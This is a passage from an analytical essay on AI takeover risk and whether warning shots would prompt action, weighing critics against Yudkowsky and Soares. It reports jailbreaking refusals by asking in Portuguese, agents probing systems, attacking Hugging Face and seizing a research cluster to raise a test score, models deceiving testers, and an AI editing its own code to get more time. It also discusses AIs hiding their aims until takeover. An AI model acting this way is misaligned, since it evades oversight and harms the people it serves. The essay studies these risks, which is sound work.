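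Christiano answered the essay within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can shape an AI deliberately as it becomes more capable. If the friendliest and smartest people had continually bred humans for friendliness, he would expect those humans to stay friendly well beyond present human ability, though perhaps not forever. He also sees no need for training on weak systems to carry over to strong ones in a single large step, since developers can keep training a system as its intelligence increases.

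Training has failed in small ways outside the conditions in which developers tested it. One example from the book appears in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a MIRI researcher's defence of the book. AI companies trained their models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the refusals. But many things do keep working when conditions change. One of Barak's commenters pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Neither example settles whether alignment will carry over to much stronger systems, but the Portuguese one at least involves AI models.

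Yudkowsky also argued that many problems will appear too late to study, including that an AI may deliberately act more aligned than it is to deceive its developers. Without other information about when problems arise, one might guess that about half of them appear before this one and half after. Roughly half of the problems would then appear only after AI had started deceiving its developers.

Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. He argued that people will die if deception goes unsolved, whatever the other problems are, and that researchers can go on to study the rest once they have solved it. This is a good answer if researchers can tell whether they have solved deception, but it doesn't help with problems that arise only in systems already able to take over. Yudkowsky thinks researchers could provoke some of those problems early in a laboratory, but they would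 have to predict which ones to look for, and then hope that a solution found in a weak system works in a strong one.

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try. He objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers already have small models of alignment failures to experiment on, and standards for understanding a model's internal workings that they can't yet meet. In Christiano's view, the lack of a second chance makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for science. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late. He also concedes that no current plan is very likely to work without a lot of revision.

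### Having failures and understanding them

Learning from a failure requires finding out what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Will there be warning shots?* with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal on 27 January 1967. Engineers found that the fire probably started because of a silver-plated copper wire near a cooling line that tended to leak. The spacecraft's door had worn away the wire's insulation. The cabin contained pure oxygen and flammable materials. The crew had to release the cabin's pressure before they could open the hatch, and the pressure controls were behind the fire.

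NASA could act on all these findings because its engineers understood each part of the spacecraft. Fifteen of the next sixteen missions succeeded, including six of the seven that tried to land on the moon. American air-crash investigators work in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the Federal Aviation Administration's detailed knowledge with keeping fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours.

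They contrast these engineers with alchemists, who watched their colleagues go mad without working out that mercury was poisoning them. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies also have plenty of failures they can't diagnose. When a model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what inside the model produced it.

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack falls somewhere in between. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, which probably explains how they acquired the tendency and gave the company something to change. But the finding doesn't explain how the tendency works inside the model, so it can't show whether retraining has removed it or only hidden it.

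Barak replies that people can control things they don't fully understand. Microsoft Windows has tens of millions of lines of code, and researchers still find serious flaws in it after decades, but hundreds of millions of people use it. He also complains that the book describes reactor and spacecraft accidents without mentioning the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. His examples show that people can manage a complicated system by repairing it as they go. But Microsoft can fix a flaw after someone finds it, and air-crash investigators can use what they learn to make other aircraft safer. For the critical attempt, developers would need to understand the system well enough to find the flaw beforehand. Engineers sometimes manage this. The book's supplement credits successful space probes, which nobody can bring back for repairs, to strong theories and a solid understanding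 of the machine.

### One jump or a hundred steps

Barak's main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares draw a sharp line through what he sees as continuous change. His version of the story has many Bobs. An early one does the work of an intern, later ones manage teams, and eventually one becomes a real mayor and then governs a province. Barak grants that all of them might hide their intentions until one ruled the world, but he finds this very unlikely because they would need to be perfect at hiding while still imperfect at everything else. If AI does end in catastrophe, he expects people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

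A commenter replied that alignment methods still have to carry over from Before to After, however smoothly the change happens. This is compatible with Barak's point, as an example shows. Suppose that developers go in one jump from a system they have tested safely to the first one able to take over, and that the jump has a 50% chance of breaking their alignment method. Now divide it into 100 equal steps, each with the same small risk r of breaking the method:

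(1 − r)¹⁰⁰ = 0.5, so r ≈ 0.7%

People survive a failure at any of the first 99 steps, and it does no lasting damage if developers notice it and fix it properly. Otherwise, the fault is still there when the system becomes strong enough to take over. The total risk therefore depends on how many of the earlier failures developers notice and fix.

| Share of earlier failures that developers fix | Chance that the first critical system is misaligned |
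|---|---|
| All | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 7% |
| Half | 29% |
| None | 50% |

Small steps are safer than one large jump only because developers can learn from failures along the way. If developers never notice those failures, a hundred small steps are as dangerous as one jump. Even in the best case, a failure at the hundredth step would be fatal, so a gradual takeoff can greatly reduce the risk Yudkowsky describes but can't remove it.

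The phrase "only one attempt" is also slightly misleading because, as another commenter put it, people are playing a repeated game that they can lose only once. Even if developers aligned the first critical system, the next one would be stronger, and a failure there would be just as final. If they took another hundred steps of the same size beyond the critical level, the chance of at least one fatal failure would be back to 50%. The risk might shrink if each aligned system helped to align the next, and Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

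The hardest case for gradualists is if AI learns to hide its aims reliably long before it can take over. Developers could then study misaligned systems only up to the level at which the systems start hiding their aims. Everything beyond that level would amount to a single jump, however many models companies released along the way. In the example, if reliable hiding began 30 steps before the critical level, the risk would be about 19% even if developers had fixed every earlier failure.

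One commenter imagined a way to get evidence from this hidden period. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try once it believes the chance is 23%. People would see nothing wrong for 22 days. If its developers can trick it into overestimating its chance by 5 points, it will act on day 18, when its real chance is 18%, which is still terrifying. Misleading it by 20 points would be safer, because it would act when its real chance was only 3%. But a more capable AI should be harder to deceive, and the commenter wasn't sure what developers should do after catching it.

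When Barak wrote in September 2025, the length of tasks that AI could do was growing about fourfold a year. He thought this would leave sizeable gaps between, say, an AI as good as a top hacker and one as good as a top national intelligence agency. At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the growth is about tenfold a year, so two models released six months apart would differ by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 2. Progress is still continuous, but each step is larger than he assumed, and developers have less time between steps.

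Later events favoured Barak on another point. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo told him that he didn't expect an AI to scheme against its own company, take over its datacentre or win its leaders' trust, do further mischief and then get caught. If he expected such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would think people had several chances to learn how to control AI of that strength. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of one of its research clusters, and the company caught them. The incident matched only part of what Kokotajlo described, because the agents were pursuing a test score and had no plan to take over the world, but it was the kind of serious, survivable failure that Barak had predicted.

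### How much depends on a fast takeoff

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Asterisk, Collier argued that people will have more than one attempt if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She thought the book's conclusion required a fast takeoff, which Yudkowsky and Soares had barely defended. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on one.

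*Contra Collier on IABIED*, by a MIRI researcher, sides with Yudkowsky and compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers would use everything they had learned from earlier spaceflights, but they would still have only one chance. Similarly, work on weaker AI is valuable practice, but on a related and probably easier task. The paper also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately made Sable, the AI in the book's fictional scenario, unable to improve itself very much until after it has taken over, to show that their argument doesn't need rapid self-improvement.

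Collier answered in the comments that Sable still changes abruptly. During a single 16-hour run, it begins to think in a way its overseers' tools can't follow, and it finds a workable escape plan. Defenders of the book replied that Sable differs from earlier models only in degree, and that real models had already produced similar thoughts about avoiding retraining. Collier asked why the lessons from those earlier models wouldn't then help contain Sable.

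Her question raises a real difficulty, because the more Sable resembles its predecessors, the more developers should have learned from them. The book's answer is that people should expect more surprises because safeguards have repeatedly failed in ways nobody expected, as they did in Portuguese. That inference is reasonable, but it falls well short of showing that developers will miss the surprise that matters most.

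Collier thinks only that people might be fine if progress is gradual, and she would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high. Her position is therefore closer to that of Yudkowsky and Soares than it sounds. They don't need a fast takeoff to show that some failure would be final, but to show that this failure is almost certain, they need either a large jump or a long stretch in which AI hides its faults.

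The speed of takeoff matters even more in deciding whether to wait for better evidence. The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025) accepts that a superintelligence could probably destroy humanity. The reviewer writes that if a company might accidentally build one overnight, nobody can safely wait for proof of the danger. But she found the claim that this could happen so suddenly the weakest part of the book's case.

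### Intelligence and power

The premise that people can't undo a failure depends on the assumption that a much more intelligent system would also be much more powerful. Collier doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. A takeover would depend on the world's defences as well as the system's abilities, so the level of intelligence it requires may not be fixed. Barak expects that level to rise as people use AI to defend themselves. It could also fall if people connect AI to more of the machinery that society depends on.

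*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) lists six linked conditions for a fast catastrophe. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, uses "fast" to mean anything from minutes to a couple of weeks. The table compares his conditions with what critics of Yudkowsky and Soares have said.

| Condition | What the critics would grant |
|---|---|
| 1. A superintelligent agent exists. | Christiano and Barak expect AI to far exceed human ability eventually, but only after many intermediate systems. |
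| 2. It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe. | Collier doubts this for biological weapons, because the necessary data may not exist. |
| 3. If not, it quickly learns the rest. | Collier doubts this too, because biologists told her the experiments would take a long time. |
| 4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control. | Christiano would grant this for a very powerful system. Barak would once AI is deeply embedded in infrastructure. |
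| 5. Knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe. | This is true almost by definition, and none of them disputes it. |
| 6. It quickly uses that ability to do so. | Christiano thinks a deliberate takeover is a serious possibility. Barak expects to see bad behaviour long before one. |

Only one of conditions 2 and 3 has to hold. Luuk concentrates on conditions 3 and 4, and takes for granted that the system would misuse its power. He argues that intelligence helps an agent choose which ideas to test but doesn't make the tests any quicker. In his model, an agent picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are any good, the smarter agent finds the next good one faster than the other by a factor of

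(β₁ + (1 − β₁)r) ÷ (β₂ + (1 − β₂)r)

where β₁ belongs to the smarter agent. Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary agent. If half of the ideas are good, the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast, because the ordinary agent does well by guessing. If one in a hundred is good, it is 8.3 times as fast. It can never be more than 9 times as fast.

We can learn little about real superintelligence from this limit, because it is the ratio of the two values Luuk chose. If he had set the ordinary agent's β at 0.01, the limit would have been 90. The model also leaves out reasoning that could replace some of the tests.

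The time needed for the tests themselves is harder to dismiss. In Luuk's simulation of physical research, where each test takes 100 units of time, even an agent that always chooses perfectly needs 902 units, or about nine tests in a row. If a real test took a month, the research would take about nine months. This would rule out a catastrophe within days, but nine months fits easily into a takeoff of one to three years. The delay would also help people only if they noticed the experiments and understood their purpose, and a system that everyone trusted might run them openly as part of a search for new medicines.

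Luuk accepts that software is an exception, because an AI can test an attack on a computer system in seconds. For software, he relies on barriers to control, such as rules that two people must approve an action or that someone must turn a physical key. In his simulation of digital research, adding such barriers cut the superintelligence's advantage over an ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because they delay both agents equally. If one agent needs an hour for a job and another needs nine, and both then wait ten hours for approval, they finish after 11 and 19 hours, and the faster agent loses most of its advantage.

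Luuk's six conditions are enough for a fast catastrophe, but an irreversible one doesn't require all of them. An AI that took two years to gain control would be just as hard to remove afterwards as one that took two weeks. The barriers he recommends also have to stay in place despite commercial pressure, since companies want their AI to do more and approvals slow it down. In a gradual takeoff, companies would have years to connect AI to banks, factories and power grids while it was still weak and mostly reliable. By the time a system was clever enough to take control, people might already have given it most of the control it needed.

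## When people recognise a warning as a warning

When people discover a failure, they still have to work out what it means. OpenAI's staff traced the alert of 27 June to a test and let the test run, so they saw part of the danger without recognising it. The optimistic argument depends on people doing better than this most of the time, and much of the debate about whether they will do so goes back to an experiment from the 1960s.

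### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley studied how people react to a possible fire. A psychology textbook from Central New Mexico Community College describes the set-up. Participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, the experimenters released white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

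Some participants sat alone, and others sat in groups of three where nobody knew about the smoke in advance. In a third version, two of the three were actors. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes their instructions, which were to look up briefly, shrug and go back to the forms. If anyone asked about the smoke, the actors said "I dunno."

Yudkowsky gives the results in an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of three (38%). Of the ten participants who were with the two actors, only one reported it, and the other nine kept working for the full six minutes.

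The result for the real groups is more striking than it looks, because a group has three chances to produce a report. If each member had behaved as people did when alone, the chance of at least one report would have been

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

To bring the figure down from 98% to 38%, each member's chance of reporting would have to fall from 75% to about 15%. That is close to the rate for people placed with the actors, even though nobody had told the people in these groups to look calm. Eight groups is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 76%, but even the top of that range is far below 98%.

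Participants who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire, not that they had been too embarrassed to leave. Grace quotes the original paper on this in *Beyond fire alarms* (AI Impacts, 2021). Many participants thought the smoke was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a truth gas meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the others in the room. If these reports are accurate, other people's calm can change what someone believes about the evidence, as well as what they are willing to do about it.

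### Why an alarm works, according to Yudkowsky

In his 2017 essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky attributes the result to what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to panic over nothing, so everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. Each person then sees that the others look calm and takes this as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm stops people from waiting for each other to act by making the warning common knowledge, even though the alarm is weak evidence of a fire. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

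Common knowledge can matter even when nobody learns anything new about the danger. Suppose ten directors of a company each privately think a project is unsafe, but each will object only if sure that most of the others agree, so nobody objects. If someone reads out the results of an anonymous poll at the next meeting, all ten can object, although the poll contains no new facts about the project.

Yudkowsky claims that no event in AI will be widely recognised as a warning, because people can always dispute what a milestone means. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about AI progress, but also that a computer could play chess without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky expects this to keep happening, because the impressive tasks that AI masters first tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

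Experts may not see a breakthrough coming either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to do something feels much the same two years beforehand as it does fifty years beforehand. He once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom thought general AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered.

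The essay makes two predictions, and the first has held up better. It is that no single development will settle the matter, and economists and AI researchers still disagree widely about what the recent advances mean. The second is that people will never be able to call general AI imminent without fear of looking foolish, at least until very near the end. This looks weaker now that Christiano can say publicly that superintelligence might arrive within a year. Fortune (2026) also reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, spoke out collectively in July 2026. Yudkowsky could reply that the end may be near, but much of the embarrassment has gone without anything like a fire alarm.

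### How people come to act without an alarm

Grace doubts that even real fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang. The person who was alone got up to investigate, while the one sitting with actors stayed put. In another filmed test, people heard a fire alarm and waited for someone to tell them what to do, then left quickly when a person in a safety vest arrived. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Witnesses said some customers had wanted to finish their meals.

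She thinks alarms mostly help in other ways. They wake people who are asleep and alert those too far away to smell smoke. The noise is unpleasant enough that people want to leave anyway. An alarm also gives a nervous person something to point to other than their own judgement. In schools and offices, people leave because an authority decided they must, long before there was any smoke, when it could decide calmly and had no reason to feel embarrassed.

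According to Grace, groups usually escalate their response to danger gradually. One person casually asks whether anyone can smell something. Another says yes, a little more seriously, and a third goes to look. Each person who shows concern makes it easier for the next. She sees something similar in the history of the ozone layer. A few scientists became worried and investigated, and in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported their concerns. Several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, likewise began with a few people worried about particular experiments. Other scientists opposed them, but the concern grew until researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks.

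She also questions whether fear of looking afraid is the main obstacle. Many harmless acts, such as wearing a cape or correcting a professor's equation, feel just as awkward in front of a group. People may simply dislike standing out. If so, a few visible allies could matter more than stronger evidence, because joining a small group is much easier than acting alone.

On this view, a respected person's public concern can serve as a better alarm than a technical advance, because someone else has taken responsibility for judging the danger. The reaction in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, fits this view well. Fortune compares it with the reactions to Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and to Ilya Sutskever leaving OpenAI in 2024. Both departures remained reference points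 for years, but neither caused the same stir.

Grace makes a good case that people can act without a single decisive signal, but her account is less reassuring about how long they take. She concedes that the usual process leans towards nonchalance, and in a footnote she suspects that people will act together on AI too late. A takeoff lasting one to three years doesn't leave time for the many rounds of cautious conversation that a society could have over thirty years.

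She suggests building an alarm. People would agree on measurable thresholds before anyone reached them, decide what must happen when each is reached, and give some authority the power to enforce those decisions. They would then have the argument early, when being cautious means giving up less. This would be harder than installing alarms in a school, where a false alarm wastes ten minutes. Stopping an AI project might cost billions of dollars, so the company would have a strong reason to argue that the threshold was in the wrong place.

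### Observations and conclusions

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern objects to the idea of a warning shot itself. He argues that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from what they observe, which is a system misbehaving without doing much harm. One person concludes that disaster was close, and another that the danger was exaggerated, since nothing bad happened. Gwern says people reason in both ways about the Cold War, when commanders came close to launching nuclear weapons several times but no city was destroyed.

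Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023. Sydney threatened users, and many of them found it funny because it obviously couldn't carry out the threats. People set its words to music and spread jokes about it, while Microsoft treated the behaviour as a fault to patch. Gwern compares such a system to a small child who coldly threatens to kill an adult. We laugh because we know that children almost always grow up to have normal morals, but nobody knows this about AI.

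He therefore thinks a promise to take the risk seriously after a warning shot is circular, because the person is promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them. Industrial accidents often follow small faults that people got used to because they caused no immediate harm. Investigators identify those faults as warnings only after the accident.

People could escape the circle by saying beforehand what would change their minds, but a useful commitment has to specify which details count, and few people can foresee those details. A writer on the forum LessWrong reported asking a researcher what evidence it would take, and the researcher said an AI taking control of a data centre. OpenAI's agents have since taken over one of its research clusters, but the researcher could reasonably reply that they had meant an AI trying to escape human control.

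Gwern's argument is weaker as a prediction that warning shots won't happen. He assumes that a warning shot causes no real harm, but the Hugging Face attack had a victim, and OpenAI called it a warning shot. People do sometimes draw the alarming conclusion, though he does show that the event alone doesn't determine whether they will.

### Alarms that come too early

Yudkowsky and Soares think that early warnings can make later ones less effective. In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book, they name this after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, when the technology is still too weak to justify it, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology improves and the concern becomes reasonable, people have already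 learned to treat it as silly.

Chatbots trained to imitate human writing claimed to have feelings early on, for reasons nobody fully understood. In science fiction, such a claim marks a dramatic turning point, but AI companies responded by telling their models how to talk about consciousness. Yudkowsky and Soares think lying, escape attempts and self-modification are following the same pattern. One of their examples is the "AI Scientist", a system from Sakana AI that tried to edit its own code to give itself more time for a task.

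Grace expects the first person who speaks up to make it easier for the next, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the opposite. Both happen, and which one happens probably depends on what people learn between one alarm and the next. Lemoine made a specific claim about an existing system, and most experts thought he was wrong. Hinton warned about future systems, and later progress made his warning look more reasonable. Coxon's resignation caused a bigger stir than Hinton's, the reverse of what the Lemoine effect would suggest, though a single comparison can't show which pattern is more common.

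Ignoring repeated alarms can be rational. If alarms come every year whether or not the danger has grown, a new one is very weak evidence that it has. The mistake is to put a mild incident and a serious one in the same category because both involve, say, an AI that cheats. Someone who saw the Hugging Face attack as just another case of AI cheating on tests would have missed how much more serious it was than the earlier cases.

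### How far evidence would move the sceptics

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much future events would change people's minds about AI risk. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The groups discussed their disagreement and looked for questions whose answers would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation doesn't recover) by 2100. Most of the answers were due by 2030.

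The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, says in its summary the discussions brought the groups only slightly closer. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, since each side could describe the other's arguments well.

The table gives the median sceptic's forecasts for some of the most relevant events. Forecasters usually started from about 0.1%.

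| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.00% |
| A warning shot | 3% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their minds about AI risk | 5% | 1.00% |

Evidence that AI could replicate on its own would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. This is a tenfold increase, although people often cite it as proof that sceptics are almost immovable. It implies that the sceptic considers the finding about ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Two independent pieces of evidence that strong would raise 0.1% to about 9%, and a third would raise it to about 50%. Real warnings are seldom independent, so their combined effect would be smaller.

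Starting with such a low estimate also limits how much people can expect it to change. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. If they did, the average of their possible future estimates would be higher than their present estimate, which they ought to raise now.

The low figure for a warning shot is more surprising. One explanation is that a deadly accident may reveal little about whether AI could take over. Another is that these forecasts probably take account of everything else the event would imply, and a sceptic might expect it to provoke a strong response that lowers the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about two disasters with large and rising numbers of deaths. The median sceptic's estimate rose to 0.32% or 1.30%, depending on the wording of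 the question.

Gwern's point also appears in the study, where Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may have imagined different events when they answered the same question. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person might picture one that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a trivial case that only technically meets the definition.

For the typical sceptic, the most informative question was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. Sceptics may assume their peers would change their minds only in response to good new evidence, or they may just be following the group. In either case, a warning might have to persuade a few respected sceptics before it persuades the rest, much as in Grace's account of escalating concern.

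People can also support action without believing disaster is likely. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance. The two groups can support corrective action without agreeing on the probability, as long as both estimates are high enough to justify the same precautions.

### Eight criteria for a warning shot

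A 2026 analysis on LessWrong proposed eight criteria for judging whether a warning shot would work. Its authors believe that superintelligence built with anything like present knowledge would kill everyone, and they favour an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI. They count a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action. It has to be:

- **likely** to happen at all;
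- **timely**, so that people can still prevent the worst;
- **visceral** enough to make an impression;
- **sudden**, so that people don't get used to it bit by bit;
- **unexpected**, because an event people had fully predicted won't change their beliefs;
- **attributed** to AI, whether or not AI really was responsible;
- a cause of **backlash** against AI development, rather than enthusiasm for more of it;
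- met by an **available response**, meaning a workable policy that already has credible supporters.

The authors did not grade the last criterion, since it depends more on preparation than on the event. The table summarises their reasoning on the other seven for a pandemic and an attack on infrastructure. They did not grade a laboratory finding of deception, so the last column applies their criteria to recent findings.

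| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | Attack on critical infrastructure | Laboratory finding of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Very plausible | Has already happened |
| Timely | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life | No |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if unusually severe | Less with each new case |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
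| Backlash | Unlikely | Unlikely at first | Little so far |

#### A pandemic

A pandemic would get everyone's attention, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped to cause it. Scientists still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza. Even if investigators traced an engineered virus to its maker, they would still have to show that AI had made a real difference. The company whose model the attacker used might not have kept the conversations, or might prefer to hide them. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts, or run a model on private computers.

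This assessment may be too pessimistic by its own standard, which requires only that people blame AI. Police might find incriminating conversations with an AI on a suspect's laptop, or the attacker might boast of using one. The public could settle on an explanation long before scientists did, and AI would be an obvious candidate. But people could just as easily blame a foreign laboratory for something AI had made possible.

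Even a clear link to AI might not lead to restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *Will there be warning shots?* that AI companies would present such an attack as a reason to build better AI for pandemic defence. If the attacker had tricked a model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. Governments busy with a severe pandemic would also have little attention for AI, while development might continue at almost the same pace.

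#### An attack on infrastructure

Cyberattacks on essential services happened before AI agents could help with them. In 2015 attackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security field remembers it. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company stopped the flow of fuel as a precaution, panicked drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. Disruption to everyday life evidently makes more of an impression than technical sophistication.

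Investigators should find it easier to connect AI to a cyberattack than to a virus. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the attackers' code changed faster than people could have written it, suggesting that AI was involved. But when a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, nobody could immediately confirm whether AI had played a part.

The authors expect any backlash to turn into demand for AI-based defence. After Anthropic discovered attackers using Claude, it argued that the abilities that helped the attackers also made Claude crucial for defenders. This argument would become harder to make if the attacks kept succeeding. In a war, though, people would probably be angry at the enemy and pay little attention to the technology.

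#### Deception in the laboratory

Researchers have already caught models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude, deceiving the people who test them. AI was undoubtedly responsible, and the evidence has come while there is still time to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that around 2010, people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. They describe the actual response as "a collective shrug".

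They think this is partly because the cases came in the least worrying form possible. Models misbehaved only some of the time, in artificial tests, and might have been playing a role. The harm a system can do also doesn't grow in step with its intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. The public may therefore see only small harms from systems that are close to being extremely dangerous.

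The three cases suggest a trade-off between certainty about AI's role and public attention. Researchers can be surest of AI's role in a controlled test, where nobody gets hurt and few people outside the field pay attention. A disaster that everyone notices is likely to have many causes, and AI may be the hardest of them to prove. The Hugging Face attack fell in between. OpenAI confirmed that its own agents had attacked a real company, but they didn't injure anyone or interrupt a service that most people use.

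### Where the criteria are too strict

The authors support a halt to AI development, so they count a response as effective only if it restrains development enough to reduce the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks that better testing, stronger security or more alignment research could make AI safe would also count a response as effective if it led to those. For example, an attack on a power grid might lead a legislature to require independent tests of new models without provoking any hostility to AI. The authors would probably say that the backlash had failed, though the tests would be corrective action in the wider sense.

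A warning needs to surprise people only if it has to change their beliefs. Many people already think AI is risky but rank other problems higher. An event they fully expected could still move AI up the list.

As with the five premises of the optimistic argument, all eight requirements are much less likely to be met together than any one is alone. An event with an independent 80% chance of meeting each requirement would meet all eight only about 17% of the time. But strength on one requirement can make up for weakness on another. A severe enough attack, for example, might cause a backlash even if experts had predicted it for years. There may also be several events, and if five independent ones each had a 17% chance of serving as a warning, the chance that at least one did would be about 60%. The real figure would be lower if the events were likely to fail for the same reason, such as a widespread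 belief that the answer to dangerous AI is better AI.

After a crisis, governments tend to adopt policies that are ready and look easy. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the United States overthrowing Iraq's government after the September 11 attacks. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to remove its government. After a pandemic, the readiest policies would be vaccines and closer checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and after a cyberattack, better defences. These are sensible measures, but none of them would make the next AI system better aligned. A disaster would lead to limits on AI itself only if someone had already drafted those limits and won support for them.

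## Whether warnings produce lasting public alarm

Experts may recognise a warning that almost nobody else cares about. The optimistic argument requires alarm to spread to voters and last until governments and companies have acted. Events in the United States in the autumn of 2026 came close to testing this. In September a researcher's resignation reached a far larger audience than similar warnings had, pollsters questioned thousands of people over the next few weeks, and in November the country voted in midterm elections.

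### Belief, worry and priority

Polls about AI measure at least three things that are easy to confuse. Belief is what someone thinks will happen, such as that AI will probably cause human extinction. Worry is how much the prospect troubles them. Priority is how high AI ranks among the issues they want politicians to address. Someone may think extinction very unlikely but worry about it because it would be so terrible, or think it likely but see no point in voting on it. Politicians respond mostly to priority, since they lose few votes by ignoring a danger that hardly anyone votes on.

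The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 about whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and which issues mattered most to them. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these three.

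| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Extinction not likely, or unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction ranked it among their top two priorities (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding could shift the first figure by a few points either way, but expecting extinction evidently made little difference to how people ranked AI. About two thirds of the voters who ranked AI that high didn't expect extinction, so they must have had other reasons.

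Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but supported bans in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls had long shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022.

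If he is right, opinion on AI could change very quickly. Yank-Jacobs worries that this would take a crisis. That would be a problem for the optimistic argument, which depends on people making AI a priority while the harm is still small.

Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance early in the year, but found that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

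### The Coxon resignation

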